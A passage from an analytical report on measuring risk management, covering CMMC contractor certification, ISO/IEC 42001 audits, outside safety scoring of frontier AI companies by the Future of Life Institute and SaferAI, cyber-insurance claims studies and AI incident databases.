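The score still measures whether protections are in place, and the department does not appear to have tested the weights against records of actual break-ins. Assessors also have to use some judgement. For example, they must reject draft documents, but they count a requirement with a temporary deficiency as met if the company has an appropriate plan for the deficiency and shows progress.

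### Self-reported scores and verified scores

Since late 2020, contractors have had to file self-reported scores with the Department of Defense, and government assessors have checked some of them. By October 2024, those assessors had examined 357 organizations. The department could therefore compare many self-reported scores with verified ones, but it does not seem to have published a comparison.

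Individual cases suggest the gap can be huge. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142, a difference of 246 points, or more than three-quarters of the scale. The company did not correct its filing until June 2023.

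In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments and missing security plans. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says the government did not allege a specific attack or breach. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment, so a contractor can be penalised for false statements even without a breach.

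These cases show that large errors happen but not how common they are, since companies that scored themselves honestly do not end up in settlements. A fair test would take a random sample of self-assessed contractors and have outsiders score the same systems within a few weeks. Already certified companies would make a poor sample because they volunteered, and many probably rehearsed first.

The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessment firms, had to meet the same 110 requirements and admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and the government assessment that followed. It explained that security staff who report a gap to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own failure. This explanation is plausible, although the Cyber AB depends on outside assessment for its existence and published no scores.

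### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. The standard does not require anyone to adopt it, and an organisation can follow it without seeking a certificate. Like the AI RMF, it covers risk assessment, effects on people, and oversight by senior managers. But its main clauses state what an organisation "shall" do, so an auditor can find that an organisation has failed to comply.

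The organisation first declares which activities the management system covers. It then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, and chooses controls to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality, testing, event logs and information for users. The organisation may leave some out, but it must justify each omission in a statement of applicability.

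A certification audit has two stages. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. At the hypothetical lender, they might pick the loan-screening model, ask for its impact assessment, and trace one risk, such as unequal rejection rates, to the control meant to reduce it. They would check that staff ran the bias test on schedule and that someone acted on the result, but they would not normally run the test themselves. The auditors return at least once a year, and the organisation must renew the certificate after three years.

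Clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001, on performance evaluation, matters most for measuring progress. It requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how and when, and to keep the results as evidence. The organisation must then evaluate the management system's performance and effectiveness. Impartial auditors must carry out regular internal audits, and top managers must review the system at planned intervals.

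This goes further than the AI RMF, whose users can skip measurement, but the clause prescribes no metric or minimum result. The lender could track the share of its systems with a risk assessment or the number of incidents that harmed customers. An auditor could accept either if the lender had a sensible reason for its choice and measured what it had planned. If the lender reported 12 incidents two years in a row, the auditor could ask what its managers had done about them, but the lender would not lose its certificate because of the number alone.

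### Pass or fail within a declared scope

ISO/IEC 42001 has no levels. If auditors find a major nonconformity, a failure that casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, the organisation must correct it before it gets a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. A company that barely passed therefore holds the same certificate as one that did superb work. Outsiders can see when a company gains or loses its certificate but not whether it improved in between, although its own clause 9 records may show that.

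The certificate also covers only the declared scope. When Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, the scope was four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Textract, which extracts text from documents. A customer that used another Amazon AI service could conclude little from the announcement. The lender could likewise certify only its 13 low-risk internal tools, leave out the loan-screening model and the chatbot, and still truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A buyer should therefore read the scope first and then ask for the statement of applicability.

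Certifying a company's management system does not certify the models within its scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, forbids a company to use its certification mark in a way that suggests its product is certified. An AI developer might replace its main model several times during the three years a certificate lasts. The auditors would check that it followed its release procedure, perhaps by sampling one release, but a hospital would still need test results for the particular version and use to know how often the latest model gives wrong doses.

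ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules that require certifiers to be impartial and bar them from consulting on management systems they certify. It covers how much time an audit should take and what audit teams need to know about AI. An auditor who knows management systems but not machine learning could confirm that a bias test exists without noticing that it used the wrong data. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, but a certifier can operate without accreditation, so a buyer should also look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

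A reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to establish because companies announce their own, and those announcements leave out organisations that failed or let a certificate lapse. CMMC has better data. The Cyber AB reported about 2,000 Level 2 certificates by August 2026, well above the 808 the department had forecast for the programme's first two years.

### Costs and who causes them

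The Defense Department gave cost as a main reason for suspending Phase 2. Troutman (2026), a law firm, cites Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with a third-party assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. The head of SmartCert, a five-person company, told the House subcommittee that the company had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, for preparation, an outside assessor and any necessary fixes.

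Defenders of CMMC reply that much of this cost comes from security measures contractors were already required to have. The Small Business Administration's figures partly support them, since about 65% of the higher estimate would remain without outside assessment. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports, says the department's internal analysis covered 997 responses to its request for comments. Companies often cited software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about what needed protection. Some also cited assessment fees, which PreVeil, a compliance software vendor, puts at $30,000 to $50,000.

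The reply is mostly right, but it understates how an outside check affects a company's spending. A contractor that claimed a score of 104 without doing the work avoided much of the cost of security, and it has to pay that cost if it expects an assessor. This is an argument for assessment if the requirements are worth their cost, but otherwise assessment makes a bad rule more expensive.

The department also says that compliance costs are driving innovative companies out of defence work. If so, average scores could rise because weaker firms left, even if no remaining firm improved.

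### Whether there are enough assessors

Officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors, according to SecurityWeek. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors.

ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck*, from another company that sells compliance services, argues that the larger problem is contractors who are not ready. Assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026, although ISI estimates that they had capacity for 1,496. PreVeil puts the number of companies that would need an assessment at about 80,000. If each needed one every three years, assessors would have to complete about 2,200 a month, and ISI's estimate of capacity is about two-thirds of that. Assessors therefore had enough capacity for the companies that sought certification in February, but not for all those that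 might need it. The true requirement may be lower, because some contractors that hold CUI can assess themselves.

Training assessors quickly creates its own risk. A 2025 audit by the department's inspector general examined how the programme authorised assessment firms and, according to Shaw, a lawyer, identified "critical weaknesses" in the process. The inspector general recommended, among other things, that The Cyber AB check employment records to confirm that a firm's certified assessors and quality leads work there. The department had told GAO that it could waive assessments if problems arose, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose.

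### Box-ticking and flexibility

The Cyber AB's submission gives critics of certification some evidence. The Cyber AB said that advisers had strongly recommended particular wording and formats to help it pass, and that it had carried out some exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations". It thought much of the paperwork did little to reduce risk, and found more value in multi-factor authentication, limits on access, monitoring and prompt updates. It mostly blamed NIST's requirements rather than outside assessment, but a company has more reason to polish its documents when an outside assessor will grade them.

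One remedy is to move from paperwork to "demonstrated control effectiveness", as the assessment firm Redspin recommends in its submission, *Reforming CMMC RFI*. At the parts maker, an assessor could try to log in with a stolen password instead of reading the login policy. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This would help with a company that prepares for one week every three years. But continuous monitoring mostly captures what software can record, so it could miss printed drawings left on a workshop floor.

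Another objection is that certification takes away the flexibility of a voluntary framework. Every contractor at Level 2 faces the same 110 requirements, and changing them takes years. NIST issued a new revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC assessors were still using the previous one in March 2026. In *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, Cummings (2026) reports that the universities' technology association asked for more flexible requirements, which it said would make compliance easier. A fixed list could become outdated even faster in AI, where methods change from year to year.

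ISO/IEC 42001 largely avoids this by letting each organisation choose its scope, controls and metrics, but that freedom makes its certificates harder to compare. Two contractors with a final CMMC Level 2 status have met the same list of requirements, while two lenders with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may have covered different systems and measured different things. A scheme for AI could require everyone to meet a short core list, such as testing before launch and keeping an incident log, and leave the rest to each organisation.

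### Where an outside check is worth paying for

Some buyers ask their suppliers for certificates without being told to. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported that 78.2% of contractors in a Redspin survey said in summer 2026 that they had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification. Only 23.3% of prime contractors, which hold contracts directly with the government, were relaxing the requirements for their subcontractors. A subcontractor whose main customer demands a certificate has little choice but to get one, even if the government does not require it. Redspin sells assessments, however, and firms that had given up on CMMC may have been less likely to answer.

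Proposals for reform differ on who should face an outside check. PreVeil would let small and medium-sized firms assess themselves, with evidence and real penalties for false statements, and keep outside certification for larger ones. Redspin would reserve independent checks for the information and contracts where a leak would do the most damage. Redspin sells these checks, but its rule is better because a stolen missile drawing does the same harm whatever the size of the company it came from. By the same rule, the lender should pay outsiders to examine the loan-screening model and the chatbot, and could assess its transcription tool itself.

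Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the Defense Department's task force has set out short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the options include clearer marking of controlled unclassified information (CUI), more consistent guidance for assessors and a narrower restart of Phase 2, but the department has not approved any of them. Clearer marking could save more than cheaper assessments, because a company that holds no CUI does not need Level 2.

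The department is also in a good position to find out whether certification prevents harm. Its contracts require companies to report certain cyber incidents, so it could compare the 2,000 certified contractors with similar companies that only assessed themselves. It would have to allow for attacks that weaker companies fail to notice. In 2021 GAO recommended that the department develop outcome-oriented performance measures for CMMC, and GAO now counts the recommendation as implemented. But the department does not appear to have published any figures on breaches at certified companies.

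## Outside scoring of frontier AI developers

The groups that grade frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, work mostly from what those companies publish, whereas a certification auditor can ask a company for its records and question its staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has a panel of experts give companies letter grades. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores companies' published safety plans against a long checklist. Both are a reasonable guide to what companies promise and disclose, but small changes in grades or scores between editions are weak evidence that a company has become better or worse at managing risk.

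### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 from model documentation, research papers, safety tests, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies, with each expert grading the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, on the US scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A), and then averages the six domain scores.

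Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one expert might give the most weight to testing by outsiders and another to how a company tests its own models. The domains count equally regardless of how many indicators they contain. The four indicators for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, together count as much as the ten for information sharing.

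The table compares the latest scores with those from the summer and winter 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
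| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety is the weakest domain, where the best grade is a D+ and six companies fail. The current harms domain is the closest to outcomes and covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, reported incidents and military use. The institute admits that this domain probably understates harm, because benchmarks miss a lot of what goes wrong in use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

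The institute cannot check most of what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It also leaves out some important practices. For example, it does not grade how much companies spend on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), because companies rarely disclose this.

An expert panel can compare a policy with a company's record and catch problems that scoring the policy alone would miss. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

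Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are harder to defend. One is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, the institute lists that statement among its own projects. A company could disagree with the statement and still manage its risks well.

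### SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. The researchers, all at SaferAI, applied 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

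Each criterion gets one of seven scores, from 0% if the framework never mentions it to 100% for exemplary treatment. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

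Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. A company that copied its peers' best passage on every criterion would score 51%. About half of the available points are therefore for things no company has yet put in writing, partly because the researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard.

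The weights affect how much an improvement raises a company's score. Under SaferAI's 2025 weights, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), having an executive risk officer counts for 17% of a category that is 20% of governance, which is 25% of the total, so it is worth 0.85% of the total score. In Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), covering the known risks from the research literature counts for 50% of 40% of 25%, or 5%. A company seeking a higher score with little effort therefore has more reason to lengthen its list of risks than to hire a risk officer.

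Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could set a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it in time and still earn most of the points for having one. The researchers also cannot tell from a framework whether the company follows it. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

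### Google DeepMind and Meta under two methods

Google DeepMind scores 0.69 points higher than Meta in the latest AI Safety Index but one percentage point lower in SaferAI's scoring. Much of the difference arises because the two assess different things. The index's experts grade Google DeepMind well above Meta on current harms (C against D-), which SaferAI does not score, and on information sharing (B- against D+), where SaferAI considers only the promises in a company's framework. The experts' grades for the two companies' safety frameworks are close, at C and C-.

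Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the winter 2025 edition, when both groups graded frameworks from about the same period, the institute's experts gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. The institute takes its indicators for this domain from SaferAI, so the two groups applied similar criteria. But SaferAI's researchers followed a checklist with fixed weights, while the experts could decide what mattered most.

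Stelling and colleagues credited Meta with describing specific threat scenarios and making more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. They marked Google DeepMind down for optional wording, such as a statement that safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary". An expert who knew Google DeepMind's safety research well might have been more forgiving.

SaferAI's order also depends on its weights:

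| Dimension | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 11% | 15% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 21% |
| Treatment 40%, the others 20% each | 21.6% | 21.0% |

Google DeepMind comes out ahead if risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves, gets extra weight, and that choice is at least as easy to justify as equal weights. Calling the two frameworks tied would be more accurate than ranking one above the other. A customer would learn more about how the companies behave from the institute's domain grades than from either ranking.

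### Transparency scores and voluntary commitments

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what developers disclose. Researchers check 100 items that a developer could make public, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use the finished model. Each item earns one point or none. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

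A developer can gain points on this index without changing how it trains or tests its models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking developers to submit reports and some disclosed information they had not published before. The later fall from 58 to 40 does not show that a typical developer became that much more secretive, because the researchers had also introduced new indicators and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI and DeepSeek.

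Other researchers have scored companies on whether they kept promises to governments. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), used public evidence to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those zeros could mean poor security, but even a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in public.

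At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies committed to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks from 12 companies and named six that had signed the commitment but not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. This commitment is easier to check than some others because doing so takes almost no judgement, but a company passes whether its framework is thorough or vague.

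Under the G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers without scoring or verifying them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the OECD's September 2025 report on the answers was one of the first to compare companies' practices in this way.

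A common format makes gaps easier to find, because a company that skips the question about outside testing leaves a blank. It is less useful for telling good answers from bad ones. A developer that gives outside testers three months with a model and one that gives them three days can both truthfully write that independent experts tested the model before release. The institute counts participation in this reporting as one of its indicators, which gives companies a reason to take part but not to answer well.

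### What a change between editions means

A company's score can change because its practices changed, because it disclosed more or less, because the criteria changed, or because the graders became stricter. The published data are often enough to rule out some of these explanations.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, but this is no evidence that its practices got worse. Its score dropped by only 0.03 points. If one of five experts grading a domain gives OpenAI a full letter less than before, the domain average falls by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.033, slightly more than OpenAI lost. The panel also gained a new member for the latest edition.

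Anthropic's overall score hardly changed, but all six of its domain grades did. It fell in risk assessment (from B to C+) and information sharing (from A- to B+), and rose in the other four. The domain grades are more useful for tracking the company because the overall score doesn't show these gains and losses.

Ranks can be even more misleading. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and its score improved from 1.10 to 1.32. But it would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because three companies that had been close to it or ahead of it lost ground.

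Grading also appears to have become stricter. In risk assessment, six of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade, although the domain had six indicators each time. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all dropped to an F. OpenAI fell from B to C+ even though the institute named it the leader in this domain and praised its broad testing. The more likely explanation seems to be that the experts expected more. The six companies could also have become worse at assessing risk within about seven months, perhaps because their tests did not keep up with more capable models.

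DeepSeek's results are especially hard to explain by the company's conduct. Its information-sharing grade rose from F to C- and then fell to D- in a year, and its overall score nearly tripled before falling by more than half.

xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, probably in part because the company did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Its score fell most in information sharing and governance. Answering the survey is an indicator in information sharing, and 16 of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, which is part of governance. The experts also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so missing answers may not be the only cause.

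SaferAI's scores show what happens when the criteria and the grading change but some of the documents do not. Its July 2025 scores for risk analysis, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), can be compared with those in the later paper:

| Company | July 2025 | Later paper | Did the paper report a revised framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | No |
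| OpenAI | 34% | 28% | No |
| Meta | 36% | 27% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 31% | 21% | Yes |
| xAI | 31% | 21% | Yes |

All five scores fell, including those of the three companies whose frameworks had apparently stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their methodology fixed over time, but at least one criterion became stricter. In July it required a company to have defined its risk tolerance for "most" risks, and in the later paper for "all" of them. A company that had defined its tolerance for three out of four risks could meet the first version but not the second. In risk identification, Meta's score fell from 33% to 23% while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 32%, again with no reported revision by either company.

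Google DeepMind and xAI both dropped some specific commitments when they revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI that could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. In the next version, it referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency and now says that it "may" do so. These changes rightly lowered the companies' scores on particular criteria, because outsiders can no longer hold them to the earlier wording. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can weaken its public wording while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

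The Future of Life Institute could distinguish stricter grading from worse conduct with fairly little extra work. It publishes the evidence it gives its experts, so it could ask the current panel to regrade the previous edition's evidence alongside the new evidence. If OpenAI's old evidence now earned a C+ for risk assessment instead of a B, the lower grade would reflect stricter grading rather than a change in the company's conduct. Publishing each expert's grades anonymously would also help, because readers could see how much the experts disagree.

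### Objections from companies and replies from graders

Mistral, which came last, objected that the institute's criteria did not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company had not answered the survey.

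Tegmark's reply does not answer the objection, which has some merit. One indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, and stopping them is much harder once they have the model's files. But most of the criteria apply equally to open and closed models. Mistral could publish a safety framework, as it promised in Seoul, or a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases its models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

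Comparing US and Chinese companies raises a similar problem, because US companies tend to publish voluntary policies while Chinese companies respond more to government rules and draft standards. The Future of Life Institute gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain so that they do not judge every company by American practice. The experts still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying a rule, and some described deferring entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

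A more general objection is that a company may do more in private than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, since the purpose of a framework is to let outsiders hold the company to it. This is a good reason to score disclosure, but a less convincing one for treating the scores as a measure of safety. The law may be widening the gap between what companies write and what they do. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to replace "will" with "may" even if their practices stay the same.

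The sharpest dispute is over promises to pause development. The institute's experts criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to stop if the risks became too great, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

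The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Critics reply that when companies measure their risk against each other's, any company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same. Both points are plausible, and together they suggest that a pause commitment is more credible if several companies make it jointly.

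*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defends part of Anthropic's change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice. If that is right, a scoring method that always gives more points for firmer wording is flawed, because it takes points from a company that admits it might not pause but not from one that promises to pause and never would. However, a firm promise also puts pressure on a company to pause by making it more embarrassing to carry on, and withdrawing the promise removes that pressure.

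Anthropic's overall grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- in the edition that criticised this retreat, because the experts also credited it with detailed thresholds, outside reviews and a named officer responsible for the policy. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic predates the change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five newer versions between February and July 2026, and SaferAI updated its online ratings that July. Anyone quoting a score for a frontier developer should therefore give both the document's version and the index's date.

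## Incidents, losses and response times as outcome indicators

One could assess companies by counting what goes wrong and timing how quickly they deal with it, instead of grading what they promise. Cyber insurers already do part of this, because they hold both their customers' answers about security and their customers' claims. Their studies link some security practices to fewer incidents, but do not prove that the practices were the cause. Nobody appears to hold comparable data on AI. Public counts of AI incidents mostly reflect what journalists report and editors record, so an organisation's own incident rate and response times are better indicators if outsiders can check them.

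### Insurance claims and security questionnaires

Marsh McLennan, which owns the insurance broker Marsh, compared its customers' security questionnaires with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. Computer Weekly reported that the customers were in the United States and Canada. For each security practice, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, divides the share of companies without the practice that had a cyber event by the share of companies with it that had one. A ratio of 2 means companies without the practice were twice as likely to have an event.

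| Practice | Companies that have it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on every system (hardening) | 96% | 5.58 |
| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |
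| Multi-factor authentication for all remote logins | Not given | 1.25 |
| Multi-factor authentication for all administrators | Not given | 0.85 |

Results like these are more useful than a maturity score because they link a specific practice to what happened at the companies that had it. But the highest ratio, for hardening, is probably based on very few companies, because only 4% lacked hardening tools. If the overall event rate of 9.6% applies to the companies in this comparison, about 45% of those without the tools had an event, compared with about 8% of those with them. Marsh McLennan does not report its sample size. In a sample of 500, the 45% would be nine companies out of 20, and the true figure could be from about 25% to 65%.

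The ratio below 1 is a reason to treat all the others with caution. Taken literally, it means that companies that required multi-factor authentication for administrators had about 18% more events than companies that did not. Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect. Alternatively, some companies may have adopted the practice because attackers had already hit them, since the study does not make clear whether each company filled in its questionnaire before its claim. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44.

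General diligence may explain some of the high ratios. Fixing critical flaws quickly should matter more than fixing high-severity ones quickly, because critical flaws are more dangerous, yet it has a lower ratio. The likely reason is that only a quarter of companies aim to fix high-severity flaws within a week, and those companies are probably careful in other ways too. Marsh McLennan considered each practice separately and warns against adding or multiplying the ratios.

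Differences between industries can also produce a ratio above 1 even if a practice has no effect. In the study, 18.8% of educational institutions had an event, compared with 7.0% of manufacturers, and 16% of educational institutions controlled administrator rights centrally, compared with 35% of manufacturers. If this practice had no effect and a sample contained 100 organisations of each kind, about 10.7% of the organisations with the practice would have an event, compared with 13.7% of those without it, because educational institutions make up more of the second group. The resulting ratio of 1.28 is well below the 2.92 in the table, so industry alone is unlikely to explain the result, but company size, budget and attractiveness to attackers could each add to it.

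Companies also answered the questionnaires themselves, at a time when insurers might refuse to cover those without certain practices. Some probably answered "yes" for practices they did not really follow. Including these companies in the "yes" group would usually make a good practice look less effective than it is.

Marsh McLennan uses the results in its own model of insurance losses, so it has a reason to measure risk accurately. But it also sells security advice, which gives it a reason to publish results that encourage companies to buy its services.

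Marsh McLennan's later analysis, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), found a much smaller difference. Organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. The company had left response planning out of its 2023 study because it was looking at how often attacks succeed, not how much damage they do. A rehearsal cannot stop an attacker from getting in, though it might keep a small breach from becoming a material one. The difference could just as plausibly arise because organisations with time for rehearsals are better run in general.

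### Security ratings and claims

A security rating avoids the problem of flattering answers because, as with CISA's scans, an outsider collects much of the evidence. Bitsight, which sells such ratings, had Marsh McLennan compare Bitsight's data on thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with data on others that had not. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that 14 of its measures had a statistically significant correlation with incidents.

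A statistically significant difference can be small. If 12% of 5,000 poorly rated companies had an incident and 10% of 5,000 well-rated ones did, the difference would be highly significant. But a buyer who always chose well-rated suppliers over poorly rated ones would avoid only one incident for every 50 suppliers. Bitsight also had an obvious reason to publicise a favourable result.

Researchers who had reviewed such studies for a journal presented several others in slides published by NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, compared claims with outside scans, and the insurer At-Bay compared them with both scans and questionnaires. If scans and questionnaires agreed, that would be stronger evidence than either alone, because they go wrong in different ways. However, the companies behind the studies all sell or arrange insurance and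 can choose which results to publish.

An insurer could settle much of the doubt about whether hardening tools reduce claims by running an experiment. It could offer free tools to a random half of the customers that lack them, then compare claims from the two halves a year later. Because the split is random, diligent companies and frequent targets would be about equally common in both halves.

Even good results of this kind would not validate a maturity tier, because they concern particular practices, and a company can reach Tier 3 with or without hardening tools. They also cover losses from cyberattacks, not harm to the hypothetical lender's customers when its chatbot misstates a fee. Researchers would need similar records for AI to study that harm.

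### What AI incident databases count

The best-known public records are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and a monitor run by the OECD. They use different definitions and produce very different totals.

The AI Incident Database records harms and near harms from AI systems in the real world, based on published reports. Each incident gets a number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the database has grown faster since:

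| Period | Incident numbers | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | About 210 |

The rate of new entries rose from about 34 a month to about 60, but harm did not necessarily rise by the same proportion. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. While looking into AI-generated videos about an election in Kosovo, Atherton also searched older local coverage, and at least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July concern Kosovo. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, so its share of the entries, about a tenth, is probably much larger than its share of the world's AI incidents.

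New entries often describe old events. The same batch includes a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023 and a wrongful arrest in 2021. The totals for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes, so a comparison of two years depends partly on when the data were downloaded.

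The count also gives every entry equal weight, regardless of the damage. In November 2026 the database listed a voice-cloning scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of about $28 million. It also listed a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. Two crashes like that one would raise the count more than one such scam, despite harming far fewer people.

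OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which developing or using an AI system causes actual harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it could cause harm. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds the more severe categories of serious incident and disaster for actual harm, and serious hazard for potential harm.

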